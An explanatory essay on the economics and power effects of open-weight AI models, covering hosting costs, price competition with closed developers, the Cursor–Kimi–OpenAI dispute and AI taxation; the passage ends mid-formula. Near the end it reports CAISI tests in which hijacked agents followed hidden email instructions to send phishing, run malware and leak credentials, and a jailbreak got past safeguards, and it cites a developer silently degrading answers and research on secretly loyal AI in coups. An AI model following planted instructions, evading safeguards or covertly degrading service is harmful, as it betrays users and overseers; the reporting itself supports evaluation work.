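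A hosting provider can spread the cost of a server over many customers and keep it busy. In *AI bill shock*, an analysis for the consultancy Analysys Mason, Allen (2026) argues that these economies of scale make it very hard for a company running models on its own hardware to match a provider's costs, especially while many providers are selling at a loss. Owned hardware also loses value quickly, needs maintenance and may respond more slowly. Its main financial advantage is predictable costs, because software agents can run up unpredictable bills when a company pays by the token. Some companies will accept a higher cost to keep confidential documents on their own machines.

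### Models for one graphics card or a laptop

Smaller models need much less equipment. Amplifying, a site that compares coding models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion. At 4 bits per weight, they would take up about 13.5 and 15 gigabytes, plus some space for the text being processed. A graphics card or laptop with 24 gigabytes of suitable memory can hold either, and Willison ran the Qwen model on his laptop in November 2026. Allen mentions small desktop computers with more than 32 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's DGX Spark workstation, which costs about £4,500.

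The saving comes with a considerable loss of ability. Mozilla found that on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Mozilla presumably meant a smaller server than the B300 machine, since K3 fits on the B300. The best open model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader at the time. A company moving to a single GPU may therefore lose far more ability by choosing a small model than by choosing an open one.

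The loss matters less for simple, repetitive work. Hugging Face reports that people use models with only hundreds of millions of weights for searching, tagging and processing documents, and that fine-tuning often narrows the gap on a particular task. A small model might summarise standard contracts well enough but struggle to write a large program.

### How much open-model use is self-hosted?

Nobody has measured the split between hosted and self-hosted use well enough to give a percentage. OpenRouter's figures cover requests it passes to outside providers, so they miss models on private machines. Download counts do not show how often or where people run a model. The survey's 79% combines developers who own a server with those who pay a host by the token.

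The term "self-hosted" is also confusing because it can include models run on another company's computers. A Runpod study, summarized on daily.dev, used records from more than 500,000 developers and found that Qwen was the most widely deployed "self-hosted" language model. The developers chose and ran the models themselves, but on Runpod's machines, so the study cannot show how many people run models on hardware they own.

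Most use of the largest models probably runs through the developer's own service, cloud companies and specialist hosts, because the hardware is expensive. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found that most providers offering K3 on its first day charged the same price as Moonshot. Small models are much easier to run at home or in an office, but there is too little evidence to estimate even roughly how many tokens they process there. Allen says only that the move to owned hardware is already present "to some degree".

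Hosted use probably accounts for most open-model tokens, because large models do many of the long tasks that use a lot of tokens. This is an inference from hardware costs and OpenRouter's traffic. It could be wrong if large companies run enough open models in their own data centres, since one private server can process far more text than the laptops of thousands of occasional users.

How much AI use a government could tax or monitor through sellers depends heavily on the missing percentage, which is the share of open-model use that runs on users' own hardware. Suppose open models handle a third of all AI use. If a tenth of that ran on users' own hardware, about 3% of all AI use would run without an outside company operating the model. If half did, the figure would be about 17%.

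## Do open models hold down what closed developers can charge?

Open models probably hold down what closed developers charge for work that open models do almost as well, such as summarising a contract. They have much less effect on the price of the newest closed models, which some customers will pay more than ten times as much to use. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would charge if open models did not exist.

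### How the ceiling works

If one host of an open model charges well above its costs, another can offer the same weights for less, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

Suppose hosts charge $3 per million tokens for an open model, and a customer thinks the better quality of a closed model is worth another $4. The customer will pay at most $7 for the closed model, because above that the extra charge is more than the extra quality is worth. If the closed model is worth $30 to the customer in total, its developer could charge up to $30 with no alternative available, but the open model limits the price to $7.

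The ceiling moves when either the open price or the value of the extra quality changes:

| Situation | Price of open model | Value of extra quality | Ceiling for closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | $4 | $7 |
| A better open model narrows the gap | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| A new closed model widens the gap | $3 | $10 | $13 |
| Chips become scarce and hosts charge more | $5 | $4 | $9 |

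The most a closed developer can charge varies by customer. Someone who wants routine summaries may value the extra quality at 50 cents, while a software company may value it at $40 because mistakes waste its engineers' time. A developer with a single price must either lose the first customer or undercharge the second. It can avoid this by selling several models, as OpenAI does with the three versions of GPT-5.6: Luna (the cheapest), Terra and Sol (the most capable).

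Some models use more tokens than others to do the same job, so customers need to compare the cost of a finished task rather than the price per token. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, found that the open model Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price in its test but cost 23% more per query than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

### Do hosts really compete?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared how many companies offered each model on OpenRouter. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In July 2026, Amazon followed OpenAI by cutting its GPT‑5.6 prices in line with OpenAI's own cuts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

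Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Competition may not explain all of the correlation, since models that cost less to run may attract more hosts.

Licences can weaken competition too. Moonshot has sought 30% of revenue for Kimi K3. A host that paid that share would need to charge about $4.29 to keep $3, which would raise the ceiling on the closed model's price in the example from $7 to $8.29.

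### Nagle and Yue's study

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens.

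Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and beat it on GPQA and a coding test, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. After accounting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones.

The paper then simulated how much customers could save by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, where an open model was both cheaper and higher-scoring, the simulation moved all of the closed model's use to it. Simulated spending on OpenRouter fell by about 70%. Applying that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market gave savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

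This is a rough upper estimate of what customers could gain by switching. It leaves out the cost of moving to another model and any quality that benchmarks miss. It also assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical. The market estimate extrapolates from $8.6 billion in the first half of the year, which implies that spending tripled in the second half.

Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because cheap closed models already exist. But this estimate assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same, so it cannot show how much open models hold those prices down. Nagle and Yue consider this effect likely but did not measure it. They also could not rule out predatory pricing, in which closed developers temporarily keep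 prices low to drive out competitors.

### Why customers pay more

Companies often want more than a model. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability. Closed developers also sell products built around their models, such as coding agents that connect to a company's files and tools. According to Mozilla, closed services usually come with security certification and an option not to retain customers' data.

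A host can offer some of this for an open model, but service varies between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared DeepSeek's own service with a system that chose among hosts of the same model. Over about a million requests, the system produced tokens about 90% faster on average. A customer who chooses hosts well can get better service from the same weights, but choosing takes work that a closed developer's customer avoids.

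Switching also costs money, because a company may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, reconnect its software and test everything again. Suppose this costs $20,000 and the company expects to use 10 billion tokens before it next reviews its choice. That is $2 per million tokens, so the closed developer could charge this customer $9 rather than $7. At 100 billion tokens, the switching cost falls to 20 cents per million, so the heaviest users have the most reason to leave. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

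In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle says some companies are reluctant to use open models because they wrongly fear that doing so will make their data public. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Buyers have so many reasons to pay more for closed models that almost any price could fit the theory that open models hold prices down. A better test is whether the prices of closed models fall when open models improve.

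### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold over 45 months, equivalent to halving every seven and a half months. Better chips and software explain part of the fall, so open models did not cause all of it.

Prices for the best models have not followed the same pattern. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in November 2025 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that, on GPQA's hardest questions, open models offered the best value at low and middle costs, while closed models mostly had the highest scores.

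Taboga's figures for July 2026 show what customers paid for different models. The last column is the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a cost that reflects how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
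| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the tests cost only 29% less because K3 used so many tokens. Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's AI company, cost about a quarter as much as K3. So for some customers, another closed model may be what limits the price a closed developer can charge.

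OpenAI's price cuts that month fit the ceiling argument fairly well. Three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, it cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The output price of Luna, which competes most directly with cheap open models, fell from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens at about the time DeepSeek released V4 Flash at 28 cents. OpenAI said it had made the models more efficient to run, which would explain how it could afford the cuts. Competition would explain why it did not keep the savings.

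Anthropic responded to cheaper Chinese competitors by adding a cheaper model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that customers were moving to the Chinese models and that Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

For some tasks, a closed model may offer no extra quality. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on writing rules that detect cyberattacks. With enough steps to finish, the open GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 per run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. A customer who cared only about this task would have no reason to pay more than $2 per run.

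### DeepSeek's price rise

In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices sharply. The table shows its output prices before and after the change, as reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

| Model | Before | From 16 August, busy hours | From 16 August, other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

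The 1,100% increase in some headlines applied only to cached input, which is text that DeepSeek has recently processed and stored. For V4-Pro, much of the rise reversed an earlier discount. DeepSeek originally charged $3.48, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*, so the new busy-hour price was 14% higher.

DeepSeek said the price increase was meant to allocate resources more reasonably, and Yicai Global reported in *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* that demand for computing was outrunning supply. Scarce chips make a model more expensive to run, so the increase does not disprove the idea that competition pushes prices towards costs.

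Other hosts can still undercut DeepSeek if their costs are lower. But Doubleword charges exactly $3.96 for immediate answers from V4-Pro and $1.98 for work that can wait. Its costs may be similar to DeepSeek's, or it may be following DeepSeek's price, which would mean hosts compete less than the theory assumes.

An increase of about $3 makes little difference to a customer paying $50 for Fable 5, but price increases matter much more among cheap models. During busy hours, the price of V4-Flash's output rose to $1.32, above the $1.20 charged for output from Luna, the closed model.

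Higher prices for open models gave closed developers more room to raise theirs. On 21 August, OpenAI instead cut Sol's output price from $30 to $20 for three months, as it faced competition from both Anthropic and Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026). Open models limit what a closed developer can charge, but competition between closed developers can push the price below that limit.

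### Does fast revenue growth refute the argument?

The strongest evidence that open models don't tightly limit closed developers' prices is how much revenue those developers earn. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

Revenue depends on both price and usage, and a price ceiling limits only the price. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Higher prices cannot explain most of that increase, because even a customer who moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $15 per million output tokens, to Fable 5 would pay only 3.3 times as much per token.

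Anthropic's costs suggest that open models did not tightly limit its prices. Its spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year, even though open models were improving, so cheap open models had not forced it to sell near the cost of computing. This does not prove that Anthropic was earning economic rent, because it still made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year.

The most likely explanation is that many customers highly value the newest closed models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic handles about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half the spending. Its customers therefore pay about seven times as much per token as the platform's other customers. Fortune describes a "death zone" for models that are neither the best nor the cheapest.

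Market prices after Kimi K3's release also suggest this. Taboga found that shares in Zhipu, Z.ai's parent company, fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2% and 5%. Investors may have expected K3 to hurt developers of similar models more than the leaders. However, the futures may trade too thinly to be reliable, and other news moved markets on the same days.

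Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Moonshot released K3 and prices fell in the same quarter, but one quarter is too little evidence to connect them to the slowdown, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

### Do thinner margins slow research?

A closed developer pays for training before it sells anything, and recovers the cost by charging more than the model costs to run. If open models catch up quickly, it has less time to do this. Suppose a model costs $12 billion to develop and can charge a premium only until an open model matches it. To recover that cost, the developer must earn $3 billion a month above its running costs if its lead lasts four months, or $6 billion a month if it lasts two. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) warns that spending tens of billions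 on a slightly better model may bring only a temporary lead.

Distillation could make the problem worse. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers are relying on research that closed developers paid for. Closed developers might then spend less on research, which would eventually leave open developers with less to copy.

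Axios quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI will have enough use to afford training without being "a gigantically high-margin business". For example, a developer can recover $12 billion by earning $6 on each of 2 billion units or $1 on each of 12 billion. The lower margin only works if lower prices bring in enough extra use and the developer has the chips to serve it.

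Competition can also encourage research, because a developer that stops improving loses its premium. Taboga points out that free software did not stop innovation in the software industry. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic medicines, which push drug companies to develop new treatments. But patents usually protect a new drug from copies for years, while a closed model's lead may last only months.

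So far there is no sign that Anthropic has cut back. Its computing costs, which cover both research and serving customers, rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. Investors are paying for much of this expansion. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But investors expect profits eventually, so a lasting fall in margins could make money harder to raise and reduce research. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. Some people would welcome slower progress at the frontier, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for it on safety grounds.

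Open developers have to pay for training too. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so developers must expect a longer-term return. If open developers stopped publishing new models, hosts could keep selling the old ones, and closed developers would still struggle to charge much for work those models do well. But each new closed model would be further ahead of the old open ones, so its developer could charge more for it.

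## Do open models spread power or only move it?

Price is only one of the things that the owner of a strong AI model controls. The owner also decides who may use the model and for what. People who see open models as a counterweight to the largest developers worry about all of this, and their argument has three premises:

1. A few companies control the most capable models, which gives them power over access, prices and permitted uses.
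2. Open weights give users a real alternative.
3. A company has less power over users who have a real alternative.

The argument that open models spread power is strong for customers who are satisfied with today's models. It is weaker for those who need the newest models, and weakest when a company or state is far ahead of everyone else.

### What a closed developer can decide

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski gives an example of a developer's power to decide how its models may be used. Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. It reversed course after researchers objected that it was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. He also says that universities have almost no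 access to state-of-the-art systems, so a scientist who wants to work at the frontier has to join one of a few companies or get permission from one. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells access to open models.

Anthropic's retreat suggests that public criticism can restrain a developer even without an open alternative. Competition between closed developers also restrains them. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic after some users balked at Claude Fable 5's guardrails and companies moved some tasks to cheap Chinese open models.

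But switching from one closed developer to another doesn't help when they all impose the same rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. A start-up that wants its own model has to begin with open weights or pay to train one from scratch.

### How Cursor built on Kimi

Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding tools of their own. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2. Within hours a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to the investor Tunguz. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed this only after users pressed for an explanation. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said it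 was proud of the result and that Cursor used Kimi through the host Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's original training in predicting the next piece of text, using mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Kimi's original training accounted for about a quarter of the total computing behind Composer 2. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started from the same Kimi weights and raised its own share to 85%.

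Cursor published these scores, with the closed models at their highest settings on the last test:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| Programming in several languages (SWE-Bench Multilingual) | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Cursor's own test (CursorBench v3.1) | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

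Cursor has a stake in these results and wrote one of the tests. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis also ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. Open weights therefore gave Cursor a real alternative to paying a closed developer for every answer.

Few other companies could have used Kimi as Cursor did, training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in several regions and running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments. Most firms can only run Kimi as it is or fine-tune it lightly. Cursor sells the resulting model, Composer, only through its own product, so Moonshot's release helped create another closed model. This increased competition, but the new power went to a company that was already large.

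### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor would keep the existing models until November but get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra.

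Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). European law offered little help. The EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

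OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access when the deadline came and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Cursor, which had been renamed Grok Build by then, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger limits on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output, though neither company has published the details.

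Cursor had alternatives, which fits the third premise, but only one of them came from open weights. Anthropic quickly promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?* (2026). Cursor had also helped SpaceX train Grok 4.5, another closed model. The 5% figure doesn't show how much of the remaining traffic went to Composer.

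OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If those guesses are right, Cursor's bargaining power came mainly from its owner. An independent start-up with an open model would have had no data centres to offer, although OpenAI would also have had less reason to cut it off.

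### The software around the model

A coding model works through a harness, the software that gives it files and tools and carries out its commands. Cursor trained Composer with the same harness its customers use. It also trains the model on customers' reactions to new versions and releases improved versions several times a day. Any company can download Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor can collect those reactions.

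OpenAI's notice showed how much the owner of a harness controls. Customers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete, background agents and the command-line tool. A programmer could pay OpenAI for the model and still lose much of what made it useful. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) predicted that such disputes would tie models and harnesses more closely together.

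Open models do little to limit the power of companies that make harnesses, the software through which people use a model. A company that builds its daily work around one harness may find it harder to replace than the model inside it. Still, a rival can build a harness for far less than a frontier model costs, and programmers can take their code elsewhere. The coding tool Cursor started from VS Code, a free code editor, and OpenAI offered an extension that would have put its coding agent inside Cursor.

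### Chips, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper, that openness alone will not break up the power of large technology companies. They contrast AI with ordinary open-source software, which a programmer with a laptop can usually copy, change and run. Access to the code provides most of what a competitor needs. A large AI model also requires data, skilled labour and expensive computing, which are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Publishing the weights lets outsiders reuse a model, but they still need those companies to run it at scale or to train a new one.

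Widder and colleagues argue that openness can make large firms stronger. Outside programmers improve a company's open software without pay, and the company can use the improvements in its products. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building AI, helped their creators set the standards that others follow. Companies also use the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation. Widder and colleagues accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect and build on models, but they deny that this is enough to create real competition or democratic control.

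Kimi K3 supports much of their case. After publishing the model, which was close to the frontier, Moonshot ran short of computing power and began negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, three of the companies whose dominance open models are supposed to reduce. But a company has less power as one of many hosts than as a model's only owner, because a host that refused a lawful use would lose customers to another with the same weights. All of those hosts still need chips, so an open release may not reduce the chip makers' power and may even increase it.

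Distribution is also becoming more concentrated. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has good reason to keep that promise, because people who run open models need chips. But it also has reason to promote models and file formats that work best on its own chips, at the expense of AMD and other rivals. Since downloads are already concentrated on a few models, a change in what the site recommends could have a large effect.

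Nvidia would find it much harder to keep a model from the public, because developers can publish weights on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and anyone with a copy can pass it on if the licence allows. The purchase gives Nvidia influence over which models people find and how easily they can run them.

### When a sponsor stops

As Alderson argues, the option of switching to open models restrains closed developers' prices, even if few customers use it. But the option lasts only while someone keeps funding and publishing new open models good enough to switch to.

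Alderson saw developers closing up by mid-2026. Later releases make the picture more mixed:

| Developer | Closing or tightening | Opening or returning |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Kept its Muse Spark models closed | Released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Offered Qwen4-Max only as a service | Released a smaller Qwen3.8 model under Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Required large companies that resell K3 to sign an agreement | Published the weights of K3.1 Pro, its strongest model |
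| DeepSeek | Raised prices for its own service | Adopted a more permissive licence |
| Amazon | Sells closed models | Released Ergo, the strongest American open model, in December 2026 |

Meta and Alibaba have resumed open releases with small models while keeping larger ones closed. A small model is useful to a firm with a single graphics card, but it puts little pressure on the price of frontier models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon are better evidence that companies will keep releasing strong open models.

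The developers that release open models have different motives, which makes it less likely that they will all stop at once. Amazon rents out the machines that run open models, so it can earn from a model it gives away. Moonshot gains attention and may collect a share of hosts' revenue. Alderson suggests that the Chinese state may subsidise its developers, perhaps heavily, but gives no evidence of how much. When Meta closed its newest models, Chinese developers were already publishing stronger open ones, so users lost less than they would have two years earlier.

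A change that affected every sponsor would be more serious. Training costs could rise so far that no company could justify giving its model away. Alderson also suggests that Beijing might merge its developers into one or two national champions, as it did with its train manufacturers. Either change could end competition at the top, even if closed developers did nothing.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

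A company that adopts Kimi or DeepSeek to avoid depending on OpenAI depends on a Chinese developer instead. If it uses Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it sends its data to a firm under Beijing's authority. The company can avoid this by running the weights on its own machines, but the model still behaves as Moonshot trained it to.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover a copy of a Chinese model running in Germany, but if a developer trains one model for both markets, their effects may reach users abroad. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that the three DeepSeek models tested echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

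The same tests found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With it, DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

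CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results are also more than a year old, and newer Chinese models may be safer. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. The model still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and helped develop cyberattacks.

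These weaknesses matter most to a company that lets a model act on its own. An accountancy firm that asks a model for a summary and reads it faces much less risk from hijacking than one whose agent can send emails and open client files. Either firm can restrict what the model may do or add its own filters, though that takes staff and money.

Beijing could also order developers to stop publishing their weights. Existing users would keep their copies but would need another source of new models. Cursor chose Kimi in March partly because there was no recent American alternative. By Tunguz's count, leading American open models were then eight months old on average, and Chinese ones seven weeks. Amazon's Ergo has since given companies a better American option, but judging by how far Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier at release, a company that refused Chinese models would still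 be more than three months behind one that used them.

### What a developer cannot take back

OpenAI's notice applied to the models Cursor was already using and to future ones. Moonshot could have refused to supply Cursor with the next Kimi, but it could not have removed K2.5 from the machines of people who had downloaded it. Likewise, if Alibaba closes its next model or Nvidia changes Hugging Face's terms, a company that has a copy of a model and suitable hardware can keep using it.

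The best argument that open models do more than move power around is that a developer can't cut off a customer's access to a model the customer has already downloaded. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic still has a supplier that can cut it off. Holding the weights also lets a customer change host, cloud company or chip supplier without changing the model. The model's licence may still limit what the customer can do, and a cloud company may still refuse to rent it machines.

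How long the protection lasts depends on how fast the model goes out of date. Composer shows that an old model can improve a good deal with further training. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights, and the newer version scored 7.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 11 points higher on Cursor's own test. But Cursor did not plan to rely on Kimi forever, and it has been training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much computing.

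Konwinski wants a more lasting remedy, a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies share enough computing to work at the frontier. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest developers. He models it on the early internet, where open protocols let people start businesses without asking a telephone company for permission. That history also supports Widder, Whittaker and West. The protocols let new companies challenge the old ones, but Google and Amazon built on them to become some of the world's most powerful companies.

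### Could open models check a decisive lead?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A much smaller lead could give a company or state dangerous power over its rivals, such as the ability to break into most of their networks.

For ordinary work such as summarising a contract, an open model remains useful even if someone else has a better one. In a conflict, however, success depends on how each side's tools compare, and a model several months behind may be far too weak.

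In hacking tests in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that the two strongest closed models completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in six and seven of ten attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so once. The network had no active defenders, so the results are only a rough guide to a real conflict. A company could use K3 to find and repair some of its own weaknesses, but it would probably miss others that an attacker with a better model could find.

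Access to the same weights would still leave the two sides unequal, because the one with more chips could run more copies. Cursor says that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. K3 can run on 32 H100s, so a data centre of that size could run roughly 31,000 copies, while a university with one suitable server could run one. The data centre's owner could search for more flaws, test more ideas and work on more problems at once.

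Faster progress would widen the gap in ability between the leader and open models, even if the lag in months stayed the same. If AI systems sped up research so much that the length of task models can handle doubled every month, a leader four months ahead could handle tasks 16 times as long as an open model could. Without that speedup, the same lead would let it handle tasks less than twice as long. The leader could also learn from everything open developers published while keeping its own methods secret.

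In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in its own country. One risk factor they identify is exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Open models reduce that risk if they are close enough to the frontier to help courts, journalists and opposition parties detect or resist an attempt. Davidson and colleagues also worry about military and government systems that obey a leader unconditionally or have secret loyalties, and open models would do little to help citizens stop an army of such systems.

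Open models are more likely to help spread power before any developer has a decisive lead. They let more companies learn how to build strong models, and they may limit the profits a leader can spend on getting further ahead. So far, closed developers have stayed several months ahead of open models without any of them gaining a decisive lead. If one did, it would be too late to rely on open models that were months behind.

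## What happens to a tax on AI use when a model can be downloaded?

A government can collect a tax on AI use from any company that sells access to a model, whether the company trained the model or only hosts it. But when a firm runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the tax office has to find the firm and estimate its use. The revenue lost this way depends mainly on whether the tax is a fixed sum per token or a share of the price.

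### Why tax AI use?

Governments tax wages more heavily than the software that may replace workers. An American employer who pays someone $60,000 a year owes $4,590 in payroll tax, and the employee pays the same amount plus income tax. The employer would owe no payroll tax on $60,000 spent on a model. Bill Gates has complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

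Governments also rely on wages for much of their revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

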